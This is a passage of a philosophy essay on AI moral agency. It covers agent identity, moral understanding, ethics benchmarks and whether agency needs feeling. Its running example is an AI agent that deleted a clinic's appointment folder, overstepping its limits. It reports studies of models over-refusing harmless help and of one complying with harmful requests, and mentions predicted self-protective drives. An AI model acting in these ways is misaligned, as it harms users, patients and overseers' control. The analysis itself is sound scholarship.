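When the drive agent writes "I deleted the folder", the "I" could refer to the model's weights, the copy running on a particular machine, the conversation, or the character that the model presents. List would exclude the machine, because he attributes free will to the whole system, described as an agent, and not to the computer that runs it, just as he attributes it to a person and not to her brain. But his view doesn't settle how many agents there are when the same weights run thousands of conversations at once.

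Whether the agent is the weights, the conversation or the character makes little difference to whether it was aware of the deletion at the time. All three are involved during the deletion, because the weights are running in that conversation and presenting that character. After the conversation ends, only some of them still exist.

If the agent is the weights, it survives, and everyone who uses the model is dealing with the agent that deleted the clinic's folder. That same agent would have been helping a stranger with his homework while it deleted the folder, with no information passing between the two tasks. Chalmers rejects this view in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports his reasons, including that a model behaves very differently in different contexts. Identifying the agent with the hardware works no better, since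 a conversation can move from a server in New York to one in Texas, and a single chip can handle many conversations.

Chalmers thinks we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin make a strong case for a similar view, on which the agent is one model as it runs in one conversation. The two views differ when a company switches models partway through a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin describe Claude completing a rhyme for "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A state representing "rabbit" became active before Claude began the next line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." If another model had taken over after "His hunger", it would have received the words but not the plan, and might have ended the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin therefore count the second model as a new mind, while Chalmers still counts one participant in the conversation.

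On both views the agent ends when the conversation does, but it can still be to blame. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller point out that an agent can be responsible for an act even if it ceases to exist immediately afterwards. A murderer who dies at the scene is still to blame, though nobody can punish him. The company may also be able to reopen the conversation. If the same model processes the transcript again, it recreates almost the same internal states, and Beckmann and Butlin allow that this could be the same agent. If the company has replaced the model, the agent apologising for the deletion could still be the one that did it on Chalmers's view, but on Beckmann and Butlin's view it would be a different agent.

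Jonathan Birch doubts that a language model contains any individual that lasts even as long as a conversation. The model produces each token in a separate pass through its network, and he thinks the psychological connections between passes are too thin to form one. If he is right, nothing exists for long enough to plan a deletion and carry it out. The rabbit example counts against this, because the plan persisted from one pass to the next and shaped the words that followed.

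The remaining candidate is the character. Beckmann and Butlin studied a conversation that had led the model Qwen 3 32B to present itself as conscious. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then shifted the stored internal states from its earlier replies about 15% towards its usual assistant character, without changing the transcript. When asked again, it called itself a "language model" all ten times.

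Beckmann and Butlin consider the view that a change like this replaces one agent with another. The restored assistant would then not be to blame for anything the "ghost" did, even though it had access to the same conversation. This is hard to accept. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, became impulsive and difficult after an iron rod passed through his brain, but people generally regard him as the same man. Beckmann and Butlin reply that bodily continuity may matter for people but not for language models, though they admit that the shared memory counts against this view.

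They also consider the view that an agent is the set of mechanisms in a model that produces a particular character, wherever the model is running. The "helpful assistant" would then survive the end of the conversation, and a user who started a new conversation would be talking to the agent that deleted the folder. It could truthfully say "I did it", but it would not remember the deletion. It would have to learn about it from a log, and could easily make Perry's mistake.

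*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that a model's weights and the character it plays both affect how it reacts to its own writing. Models were more certain about the next word when processing text they had written, even when the researchers told every model to write as a pirate. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the effect was strongest when the model both wrote and processed the text as its default assistant character. The greater certainty could come from familiarity, so it doesn't show that a model thinks of the text as its own. But the findings don't support treating either the weights or the character alone as the "I".

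Courts have to decide cases before philosophers agree on what counts as awareness of one's own actions. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an investigation into illegal network access in which some of the AI agents involved shut down months ago. They propose a legal entity that humans own and AIs run, with its own property, so that a victim could still sue it after the individual agents had shut down. This could get the clinic compensation, but it wouldn't show that the entity had known it was deleting the folder.

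## Understanding why an act is right or wrong

The drive agent could know that it had deleted the clinic's appointment list, and that patients would miss their appointments, without understanding why this was wrong. An agent that had only the "right" and "wrong" labels that Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller's function would give to acts couldn't say what was wrong with any of them.

### Hills's six abilities

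Suppose Nadia has promised to drive a friend to a job interview. On her way to pick him up, she sees a cyclist lying beside an empty road, bleeding badly. She ought to stop, even though this means breaking her promise.

If Nadia decides to stop by tossing a coin, she reaches the right verdict but doesn't know that it is right. If she phones her sister, who has excellent judgement, and her sister tells her to stop without explaining why, Nadia plausibly does know that she should stop. But she may still not understand why. For that, she has to see that the cyclist could die without her help, while her friend can call a taxi.

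The philosopher Alison Hills argues that understanding why an act is right consists of six abilities. Nadia has them if she can:

1. follow the explanation when her sister tells her about the bleeding and the taxi;
2. give that explanation in her own words;
3. work out from the facts about the cyclist and her friend that she should stop, without anyone telling her the answer;
4. reach the right answer in a similar case with different facts, such as one where the cyclist has only grazed a knee and the friend is in labour and needs to get to hospital;
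5. find the right explanation when she knows only that she should stop, and so mention the bleeding rather than the price of the bicycle;
6. explain the answer in the similar case, where she should keep driving.

Nadia could pass much of this test by memorising a good answer about the bleeding cyclist. The fourth and sixth abilities are harder to fake because they involve changed cases, and her memorised answer would be wrong if the cyclist had only a grazed knee.

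Hills thinks understanding can even exist without knowledge. Suppose you read in an accurate textbook that Stalin killed millions of people, but you could easily have picked up an unreliable one. On her view, you don't know that he did it, because you picked the accurate book by luck, but you can still understand why he was evil.

*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* rejects this separation and argues that moral understanding simply is the ability to know right from wrong. It also objects that Hills's list leaves out the importance of first-personal experience. Someone who has lain injured by a road while cars went past may understand Nadia's situation better than someone who can recite all the reasons for stopping. (Whether a machine would need to have felt pain is a question about consciousness.)

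A further objection is that someone could have all six abilities and still not see how they bear on her own decision. Nadia might explain perfectly why it is wrong to drive past and still drive past. Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, calls the ability to recognise and understand reasons analytical competence, and the disposition to act on them practical competence. Hills's list covers only analytical competence, but it is still a useful test for machines because it breaks understanding down into abilities that researchers can check.

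### Can morality be written as rules?

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that machines can't make moral judgements as people do. They were writing about autonomous weapons, but the argument is general:

1. No finite set of rules gives the right answer in every situation to someone who has no moral judgement of her own.
2. A computer can only apply rules that people have written for it.
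3. So a computer can't do what moral judgement does.

The first premise is easy to support. Under the rule "Keep your promises unless someone is badly hurt", Nadia would have to stop even if an ambulance crew were already treating the cyclist. She could add an exception for ambulances, but she would then need another for cases where the crew was waving for help. The argument doesn't depend on the more radical view, held by some philosophers such as Jonathan Dancy, that morality doesn't need principles at all. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, wrote that every rule of conduct needs exceptions, and Kantians also need judgement to decide what principle someone is acting on.

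The second premise has held up much worse, because developers don't write rules about specific things like cyclists for a language model. Lazar recalls that he mostly considered machine ethics a waste of time until about mid-2022, when people were still proposing to translate Kant's categorical imperative into programming languages. He now thinks the best systems probably reason about morality better than the median human.

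The first premise concerns rules that a person with no moral sense could read and apply. A defender of the argument could point out that a trained network also follows rules, since it is a computer carrying out a formal procedure, but a list of several billion numbers isn't a rule of that kind. If the premise excluded every formal procedure, it could also rule out human judgement, since a brain may be a physical system that a computer could in principle simulate.

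Two problems remain when developers train a model instead of programming it. First, if no set of rules captures the right answers, developers have no complete specification to check the model against and can only test it on more cases. Second, a trained model may still rely on the kind of proxies that Véliz described, and go wrong on an unfamiliar case.

Lazar, Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury have some evidence on the second problem. They made "ladders" of seven statements, each describing an option with more of some good feature, or less of a bad one, than the option before. They had models choose between each rung and 30 unrelated statements. A model with coherent values should pick higher rungs more often. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, compared with 10% for a model that had completed only the first stage of training. The best models also seemed to do better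 on subjects close to those covered by their later training, but Lazar hasn't yet tested whether that training is the reason.

He also draws a different conclusion from the first premise. He thinks agents need moral competence of their own because nobody can list rules for everything an AI agent might face, just as nobody can for a person.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have a second argument, which would stand even if morality could be written as a short list of rules. They claim that a machine that always judged correctly would still not act for the right reasons.

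In "Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons," Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser imagine a racist who joins the army in a just war because he longs to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity. He kills only legitimate targets, so his conduct is the same as a good soldier's, but there seems to be something wrong with sending him. They think there also seems to be something wrong with sending a sociopathic soldier who can't appreciate moral reasons at all, and they consider autonomous weapons similar to the sociopathic soldier in the relevant respect.

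Purves, Jenkins and Strawser hold that acting for a reason requires certain attitudes, and that machines have none of them. Davidson's theory requires a belief and a desire. T. M. Scanlon requires something like a belief that a fact counts in favour of the act, and Mark Schroeder requires the fact to strike the agent as salient when the agent thinks about what to do. Greater accuracy wouldn't answer their objection to autonomous weapons, though Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that a large enough gain in accuracy might outweigh it.

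Learning from examples doesn't refute this argument, but the argument depends on the claim that machines lack beliefs and desires, which functionalists reject. Suppose a driverless taxi sees the cyclist and stops. If it would have done the same for a fallen branch, it was only avoiding an obstacle. But if a state that represents her injuries caused it to stop and call an ambulance, and it would not have done so had she been sitting up and laughing, a functionalist can say that it stopped because she was hurt. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would need to explain what is missing from that description, and they doubt that a machine could have the missing element.

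### The moral decision machine

Zacharus Gudmunsen describes a "moral decision machine", an artificial agent that responds to moral reasons by deferring to others. The taxi would be one if, before each decision with moral stakes, it sent a description of the scene to Nadia's sister and did whatever she advised. It would stop for the bleeding cyclist and drive past the one with the grazed knee. Gudmunsen thinks such a machine would show that critics are wrong to say machines can't respond to moral reasons, because its conduct would change whenever those reasons changed. He doubts that this makes it a responsible agent, because it can respond only by deferring.

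The taxi gets the right answers, and if a reliable source can pass on moral knowledge, it may know that they are right. But it has hardly any of the abilities Hills describes. Without the phone line, it couldn't get from the cyclist's injuries to the conclusion that it should stop. It also stops because the sister said so, not because somebody is bleeding. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* cites Philip Nickel's "recognition requirement", that a moral agent must act from an understanding of the moral claims that bear on its actions. If Nickel is right, testimony can give an agent knowledge without making its actions morally worthy.

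Some philosophers see nothing wrong with taking moral advice from someone who knows better, and in Nadia's case this seems right. If she can't decide what to do, she should phone her sister. But Nadia noticed that there was a moral question, chose someone with good judgement, and would be appalled if her sister told her to run the cyclist over, whereas the taxi would do it. An agent that defers about everything has no moral view of its own that could make it doubt its adviser, so whether it acts well depends entirely on who that adviser is.

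Whether a language model defers in the same way depends on whether it can handle new cases alone, as the fourth and sixth abilities require. The fact that it learned about morality from human writing and its developers' corrections does not show that it defers, since Nadia also learned about morality from others, namely her parents.

Some models seem to defer too much to rules. Lazar, Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali asked models to help people get around unjust, illegitimate or absurd rules in cases where helping would harm nobody. They also included requests that a model would be right to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate. Grok was about as poor at telling them apart, but it erred toward helping and complied with many of the harmful requests. Claude and Gemini distinguished the two kinds better. Lazar attributes these results to training rather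 than to a limit on what the models can do. If so, a model may be able to recognize that a rule is absurd and still enforce it.

### Performance and competence

A high score on an ethics test could come from understanding, from deference, or from having seen the answers. Julia Haas and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, address this problem in a roadmap that *Nature* published in February 2026. They argue that the evidence so far concerns moral performance and doesn't establish moral competence, which requires giving appropriate answers because of morally relevant considerations. They name three challenges in testing for competence.

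*Moral Competence Before Moral Content (2026)* describes the "facsimile problem", in which a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Because models have been trained on the standard dilemmas and the commentary on them, Haas and colleagues want new questions that would expose a model that is guessing what people want to hear. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of a co-author's university, one of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother, a case few textbooks cover.

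Another challenge is moral multidimensionality, meaning that what is right depends on many considerations at once. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but not if you are planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues propose changing many such details in a scenario, some morally relevant and some not, to see which ones affect the model's answer. They would also vary the wording and format, since models are sensitive to small changes in both and have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

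The remaining challenge is pluralism. Moral norms vary between cultures and between areas of life, so tests can't rely on a single set of correct answers. Haas and colleagues suggest that developing tests for particular cultures may take a global effort.

Swapping details is the most useful of these proposals because it directly tests Hills's fourth ability. In Nadia's case, changing the bleeding to a graze should make a difference, but changing the colour of the bicycle should not.

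Researchers have rarely tested models like this. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025. All but one tested whether models gave acceptable verdicts, but fewer than half asked for justifications. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information, and only one required models to pick out what mattered from a raw stream of information.

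Joshua May, one of Haas's co-authors, doesn't believe that current systems have moral competence, but he thinks future ones might. Part of the disagreement is about what "moral competence" means. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that some people reserve the term for agents that are motivated by morality and concerned for others. The paper denies that current models have moral competence in that sense. Haas and colleagues' definition requires less, so a model could be competent by their standard and still not be a moral agent.

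### Burying the relevant facts

Kilov and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could find the morally relevant facts for themselves. They gave six models 12 short moral stories from earlier research and asked them to identify the relevant features, weigh them, say why each one mattered, reach a conclusion, and list any other information that would help. Members of the public answered the same questions, and the researchers picked the best human answer for each story. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs.

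The researchers gave each model a score β, with the human answers fixed at 0, so that the probability of a judge preferring the model's answer to the human one was

P(model preferred) = exp(β) / (exp(β) + 1).

A second experiment used 12 new stories without morally loaded language, in which the relevant facts were hidden among irrelevant ones. The table converts the scores for identifying relevant features into probabilities, where the difference from the human answers was statistically significant.

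| Model | Standard stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |

On the standard stories, no model did significantly worse than the human answers at any of the five tasks. On the new stories, three models did worse than people at finding the relevant features, and Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighing them. None differed significantly from people at explaining why the features mattered or at reaching a conclusion. The models seem to have had trouble noticing what was important, which Nadia has to do before she can use any of Hills's abilities.

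The drop is real but modest, and burying the facts may not explain all of it. The models could have seen the standard stories in training, whereas the new ones were unfamiliar as well as cluttered. The judges may also have been responding to style. Kilov and colleagues included answers by professional moral philosophers in the second experiment, and these did no better than the public's, so either moral philosophers have no special skill at this task or the judges couldn't recognise it.

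### Results on newer models

Newer models handle irrelevant material much better. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,000 generated cases. Each model listed the morally relevant features of a case before and after the researchers added irrelevant details, an emotional anecdote or an unrelated chat.

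To compare the lists without a human judge, they converted the features into vectors, matched each feature to the closest one on the other list, and averaged the cosine similarities, which are 1 for vectors that point the same way. The averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, while lists from the same model for two unrelated cases scored only 0.57 to 0.69. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, often scored no higher on the cluttered cases than the other models did on unrelated ones, so the method can detect failure.

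This is good evidence that clutter no longer changes the best models' answers, but it doesn't show that those answers are right, since a model that overlooked the same important fact every time would also score well. The study also had no human comparison, so it doesn't show that the newer models would outperform humans on the test where Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than them.

A second group of studies measures how many relevant considerations models can find. For *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), philosophers wrote detailed marking criteria for moral dilemmas, and even strong models' answers met only about 60% to 75% of them. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), Zhu and Lazar suspected that this comparison was unfair, because the philosophers had been asked for criteria and the models for an essay. When they asked models for criteria too, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and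 Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. Making the philosophers' criteria less narrow also raised the average essay score from 71% to 89%.

However, Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81% of the points. This could be because it is nearly as good at ethics as GPT-5.4, or because it is not very hard to list many sensible considerations.

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) suggests the second explanation. The researchers put short emotional stories, such as one about a foul smell, in front of simple moral choices, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Unpleasant stories cut Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing the moral option by more than 30% on average, even where the right choice was obvious. GPT-4.1 was mostly less affected. Irrelevant details affect people too. In older experiments,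 the noise of a lawnmower made them less helpful and the smell of cinnamon rolls made them more so. But if a model can list four-fifths of what philosophers consider relevant, and then chooses not to help an accident victim because of a story about a bad smell, it isn't basing its choice on that list.

### From explanations to reasons

If Hills is right that moral understanding is a set of abilities, tests can provide direct evidence of it. If a model judges the cases of the bleeding cyclist and the grazed knee correctly, explains both judgments, and keeps doing so in cases nobody has written about before, it has at least some understanding of why Nadia should stop. It would be unreasonable to demand more of the model than of a student in an ethics exam.

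The exam doesn't show whether the explanation had anything to do with the verdict. A model might reach its verdict because the story resembles others in which stopping was right, and then write a good explanation that played no part in the verdict. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results don't settle whether models judge for the right sort of reasons. Researchers can get some evidence by changing the fact that the explanation relies on. If the model's explanation is that Nadia should stop because of the bleeding, its verdict should change once a doctor has the bleeding under control. Researchers can also apply List's test of causal control to the internal state that represents the injury. Neither test will satisfy someone who thinks that taking a fact as a reason requires more than this kind of causal role.

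Written tests also measure little of practical competence, because every question makes it obvious that there is a moral issue to consider. A better test would give the taxi a passenger who is late for an interview, show the cyclist at the edge of a few frames of its camera feed, and instruct it only to take the fastest route.

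## Whether moral agency requires consciousness, emotion or empathy

A driverless taxi might stop for a bleeding cyclist because she is hurt, and explain correctly why that matters, without feeling anything for her. Some philosophers think this lack of feeling means the taxi is not a moral agent, however well it behaves.

Véliz imagines a creature standing on a woman's foot. The woman says that it hurts and asks the creature to stop, and it steps back. But the creature has never felt pain or anything else, and Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason the woman gave. She calls it a "moral zombie", a being that acts just as a human moral agent would but experiences nothing.

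### Experience, sentience and moral emotion

Philosophers who exclude the zombie don't all agree on what it lacks. They have proposed three requirements:

- **Consciousness:** a moral agent must have experience of some kind, even if it only sees colours and shapes.
- **Sentience:** a moral agent must be able to feel pleasure or pain.
- **Moral emotion:** a moral agent must feel emotions such as guilt and compassion, or share the feelings of others.

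A creature that could see a square but never felt good or bad about anything would be conscious without being sentient. A mouse presumably feels pain but not guilt. Anything that feels guilt is also sentient and conscious. Showing that moral agents need no experience at all would therefore refute the requirements of consciousness, sentience and guilt, but showing only that they don't need guilt would not refute the other two.

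Semler tries to show that moral agency does not require conscious experience. She imagines engineers who can give a robot any capacity except consciousness. She argues that their robot could still act intentionally, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality, and would therefore be a moral agent.

### Action and deliberation

Himma thinks the robot would fail at an early stage, because it couldn't deliberate. His argument is:

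1. A moral agent must be able to reason about what it ought to do.
2. Only a conscious being can deliberate in this way.
3. So a moral agent must be conscious.

Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, quotes him as holding that "the very concept of deliberation presupposes the capacity for conscious reasoning". He also thinks that understanding, in the sense of being able to form and apply moral concepts, presupposes consciousness.

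The second premise is plausible if "conscious" means access conscious, since someone choosing between two jobs must have the salaries and commutes available to compare. But Himma's conclusion is about experience, and the concept of deliberation doesn't obviously require the comparison to feel like anything.

Semler points out that drivers often brake without being aware of it. This shows that a conscious being can do some things unconsciously, which Himma could accept, since he requires only the capacity for conscious reasoning. Her better argument is that the mental states that cause actions need not involve any feeling. Kaitlyn's belief that Switzerland is a country leads her to pack her passport for Zurich, but having that belief doesn't feel like anything. Thea can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling any longing for it.

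Desire is the harder case, because some theories define it in terms of pleasure. Semler objects that if getting what we want causes pleasure, the pleasure can't be the desire, since a cause is distinct from its effect. This doesn't refute a theory on which wanting something means enjoying the thought of having it, because that enjoyment comes before we get what we want. Thea also wants the marker only as a means to something else. Semler traces her desire to a wish to share her knowledge, and suggests that this wish needn't involve any feeling either. A critic could reply that Thea wouldn't care about sharing her knowledge if she had never enjoyed anything.

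### The concept of wrongness

Raffaele Rodogno argues that a being without emotions couldn't fully grasp what "morally wrong" means. Semler's account of his argument comes to this:

1. To grasp the concept of moral wrongness, one must know when certain emotions, such as guilt or indignation, are justified.
2. Nobody can know this properly without having felt such emotions.
3. A moral agent must grasp the concept of moral wrongness.
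4. So a moral agent must have felt moral emotions.

Rodogno compares an unfeeling agent to a blind woman with a device that detects the frequency of light from whatever she touches. She can tell that a tomato is red and draw most of the conclusions a sighted person would. But he thinks she can't grasp why some colours make people calm or happy, because that depends on how the colours look.

Semler replies that denying that the blind woman has the concept of red is far too strict. She can learn that blue calms people, and she might work out that red suggests anger because blood and fire are red. Semler argues similarly that when a friend breaks his arm, we think about his pain without feeling it. An agent that had never felt pain could know that people want it to stop, that it changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough for the agent to know its obligations.

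The blind woman depends on sighted people, however, because somebody had to tell her that blue is calming. A machine might depend on us in the same way, learning from our writing which acts make people indignant. That would be a serious weakness when people's feelings are mistaken. Many slave owners felt no guilt, and a machine that had learned about wrongness only from their reports would have had no reason to object to slavery. But a machine that also knew what enslaved people wanted and how they suffered could conclude that the owners ought to have felt guilty.

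### Caring about the reasons

Véliz's argument is about motivation more than concepts:

1. To act for a moral reason, an agent must value something, such as another person's welfare.
2. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can value anything.
3. A moral zombie can't feel pleasure or pain.
4. So a moral zombie can't act for moral reasons, and is not a moral agent.

She thinks the same applies to algorithms. If an AI felt nothing, its "values" would be items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight. People, by contrast, have what she calls an "internal moral lab". When we consider an action that would injure someone, we remember what pain is like, our stomachs tighten, and we hold back.

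Semler argues that an agent could detect someone's pain from a description or from brain activity without feeling it, count the pain as a reason against an action, and change its decision accordingly. People sometimes make moral decisions in a detached way too, and we don't conclude that they were ignoring the reasons. Feelings can also make our decisions worse. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has suggested that armed robots might behave more ethically than soldiers because they don't become frightened or frustrated.

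Véliz objects that nothing would matter to an unfeeling agent, so nothing would move it in the right way. She follows David Hume, who held that beliefs can't motivate people to act morally without passions. She could still accept that an unfeeling agent might make better decisions.

Semler answers that if only feelings could motivate us, we would help others only to feel good, and most philosophers reject that view of human beings. But Véliz's position doesn't depend on that view, because a man moved by a feeling of compassion for a beggar wants the beggar to eat, not a pleasant feeling for himself.

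A better answer, from Semler, is that Hume's point doesn't require desires to be felt. She cites Philip Pettit's description of the modern Humean account, which identifies a desire by how it works with beliefs to produce action. On this account, the creature standing on the woman's foot could want her not to be in pain. That desire would be a state that made it step back, look for ice and watch where it put its feet in future. Semler adds that such an agent might have more desires about others than about itself, since satisfying its own desires would give it no enjoyment.

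Véliz would call this a mere manner of speaking. She says the same in reply to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who predicted that advanced systems would develop "drives" to protect themselves and acquire resources. She argues that human drives influence us through how they feel, and that a machine's goals don't influence it in that way.

But feeling an urge isn't the same as valuing its object. Frankfurt's unwilling addict feels his craving intensely and wants not to act on it. If a strong feeling isn't enough for valuing, Véliz has to say what else is needed and why it requires feeling. People also care about things they will never experience, such as how their grandchildren will live after they themselves have died. This shows that something can matter to an agent without ever affecting how the agent feels, though it doesn't prove that an unfeeling being could care, because the grandparents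 have feelings now.

### Understanding harm without having felt it

Hills's list of abilities doesn't mention feeling, and Semler thinks an unfeeling agent could have them all. In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) adds that the feeling of having understood something is a poor guide to whether one has. A teacher who wants to know whether a student understands a topic asks questions about it rather than trying to find out what understanding feels like to the student.

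It still seems odd to say that someone could understand why torture is wrong without any idea of what pain is like. Semler tries to weaken this intuition with cases in which people understand harms they have never suffered. Someone who has never been a refugee can see that being one matters morally. Nobody knows what it is like to be an octopus in pain, but people can understand why it would be wrong to hurt one. Even a related experience may not help much. A person with depression could reasonably object to a friend who claimed to understand the illness from having once been sad.

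Everyone in these examples has felt something, though. Véliz agrees that a person who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. She requires only that a moral agent have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like. People need food even though they don't need any particular food, and an agent might need experience in the same way. Semler's cases show that no particular experience is necessary, but they don't show that an agent could do without any.

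Semler recognises this gap and replies that her opponents have to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and how a little experience of pain could help someone understand the rest of morality. The second demand is reasonable, because it is hard to see how having burned a finger would help a person understand what is wrong with rigging an election.

Her opponents have a better answer to the first demand, at least for pain itself. Much of what is bad about pain is how it feels, so an agent that has never felt anything may know that pain is bad without fully knowing why. Semler allows that such an agent's understanding might be less rich than ours. But responsibility can't require very much understanding, because many people who do wrong have only a vague idea of what their victims go through, and never having felt severe pain doesn't excuse a torturer.

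### Being able to suffer punishment

Another argument concerns what happens after the wrong. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed an atrocity. Suppose an aircraft with no human pilot bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. Sparrow's case against blaming the aircraft is roughly this:

1. An agent can be responsible for a wrong only if others could punish it for that wrong.
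2. Punishment works as punishment only on a being that can suffer.
3. The aircraft can't suffer.
4. So the aircraft isn't responsible.

Building a weapon that can suffer wouldn't easily solve this problem, because such a weapon might deserve as much protection as the soldiers it replaced, which would defeat the purpose of sending it. If the programmers and commanders aren't to blame either, nobody is left to punish. In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Cogley calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection to using such weapons.

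Himma claims more broadly that praise and censure make sense only for beings that can feel states such as pride and shame. Véliz agrees about punishment. She thinks locking a robot in a cell would only look like punishment, because losing one's freedom is a punishment only for someone who values it.

The first premise conflates deserving blame with being open to punishment. A murderer who dies at the scene deserves blame but can't be punished. Sparrow could reply that the murderer was at least the kind of being that can suffer, but this doesn't explain why the capacity to suffer matters to whether he did wrong knowingly and for bad reasons.

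The second premise is also open to question. A prison sentence causes suffering, but it also stops the prisoner from doing what he wants. If a machine could have desires in Semler's functional sense, people could frustrate them. People could also correct or restrict the machine to prevent further harm, and condemn what it did. These responses would leave out retribution, which aims to make the wrongdoer suffer because he deserves to. Those who think responsibility is essentially about deserving to suffer will therefore side with Sparrow, but those who think it is mainly about who acted, and for what reasons, need not do so.

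Semler accepts that some ways of treating responsible agents would make no sense for her robot. For example, praising it to make it happy would be pointless, though she thinks it could still deserve the praise. She also admits that her argument won't persuade philosophers such as P. F. Strawson and David Shoemaker, who consider emotions central to responsibility. A robot that injured someone could pay compensation and change its behaviour, but it couldn't feel the remorse that many victims want more than money.

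Véliz's greatest worry about calling algorithms moral agents is that people would blame the algorithm, and its designers and owners would escape blame and become reckless. This is a good reason to be careful about whom we hold to account, but it isn't evidence about whether algorithms are moral agents. Blaming one party also doesn't excuse another. If a surgeon operates drunk and the hospital manager knowingly lets him, both are to blame for the result.

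### What the zombie can prove

Semler and Véliz both appeal to zombies but draw opposite conclusions. Semler imagines a functional duplicate of a human that has harmed someone. It knows it did wrong, explains why, and offers the victim compensation, but it has no feelings about any of this. She sees no good reason to deny that it is responsible.

Semler writes that the zombie "knows that what it did was wrong". Véliz would say that it only behaves as if it knew, so Semler is assuming one of the things in dispute. She makes a similar assumption when she uses the zombie to answer Rodogno. She says that having a concept is, roughly, being able to use it accurately and in sophisticated ways. By that standard, a functional duplicate of a human has concepts, because it uses them exactly as humans do. Anyone who thinks that possessing a concept takes more than using it won't accept the standard.

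The opposite intuition, that zombies could not be moral agents, is no better as evidence. Gudmunsen argues that people who have it are relying on the theory that moral agency requires consciousness, so they can't use it to support that theory. He imagines two fireplaces, only one of which contains phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed was released in burning. Someone who accepted the phlogiston theory would feel sure that only that fireplace could have a fire in it, but his certainty would come from the theory and so would not be evidence about fire.

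The zombie is a good reply to critics who say that a being without experience couldn't notice distress, weigh reasons or tell wrongs from harmless acts, because by definition it behaves as a conscious person does, through the same kind of internal process. The reply doesn't work against a critic who accepts all this but says that the zombie's weighing still isn't valuing. That critic thinks feeling is part of what valuing is, so pointing to more things the zombie can do doesn't address the objection.

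The argument also depends on zombies being possible. Some philosophers think that anything with the same functional organisation as a human being would have to be conscious. If they are right, Semler's duplicate would have feelings, and Semler couldn't use it to show what an agent without them would be like. A robot that worked quite differently from us might still be an agent without feelings, but Semler couldn't assume that it had our other capacities.

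Semler also offers a more modest conclusion, that she has shifted the burden of proof to her opponents. This claim seems fair for action and for responding to reasons, where her opponents have mostly pointed to how humans happen to do these things. It is less clearly fair for understanding pain, because there they can say what the zombie lacks.

### Psychopathy and autism

Philosophers have no known moral zombies to study, so they have looked for evidence in people whose empathy is unusual. Cognitive empathy is the ability to work out what someone else is thinking or feeling, and affective empathy is sharing the feeling. A swindler who can tell that a widow is lonely and uses this to get her money has cognitive empathy but perhaps no affective empathy for her. A baby that cries because another baby is crying may have something like affective empathy without cognitive empathy.

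Jeanette Kennett argued in 2002 that moral agency doesn't require empathy. She said that autistic people, like psychopaths, lack empathy, but that many autistic people think carefully about right and wrong and try hard to do what is right. If so, a lack of empathy can't be what stops psychopaths from being moral agents. Kennett thought autistic people's moral concern fit Kant's picture of morality, in which we act from respect for reasons, better than Hume's.

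Elisa Aaltola replied in 2014 that Kennett had failed to distinguish cognitive from affective empathy. Aaltola relies on an account in which autistic people tend to have difficulty with cognitive empathy but have strong affective empathy, while psychopaths show the opposite pattern. If that account is right, comparing the two groups supports the view that moral agents need affective empathy, because autistic people have it and are moral agents, while psychopaths lack it and behave badly.

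Aaltola's distinction weakens Kennett's argument, but it doesn't establish her own conclusion. Semler points out that psychopaths might be bad moral agents, who understand morality but don't care about it. Even if they aren't moral agents, the cause could be something else, such as their problems with rational self-control. Psychopaths and autistic people differ in too many ways for us to tell from comparing them which difference matters. Neither group is uniform, and an autistic person may be very good at reading other people.

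Véliz sides with those who doubt that psychopaths are full moral agents. She says they can report what other people consider wrong without having any moral conviction of their own. She also cites evidence that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous, and suggests that people who feel less pain may find it harder to care about the pain of others. But this correlation could have other explanations.

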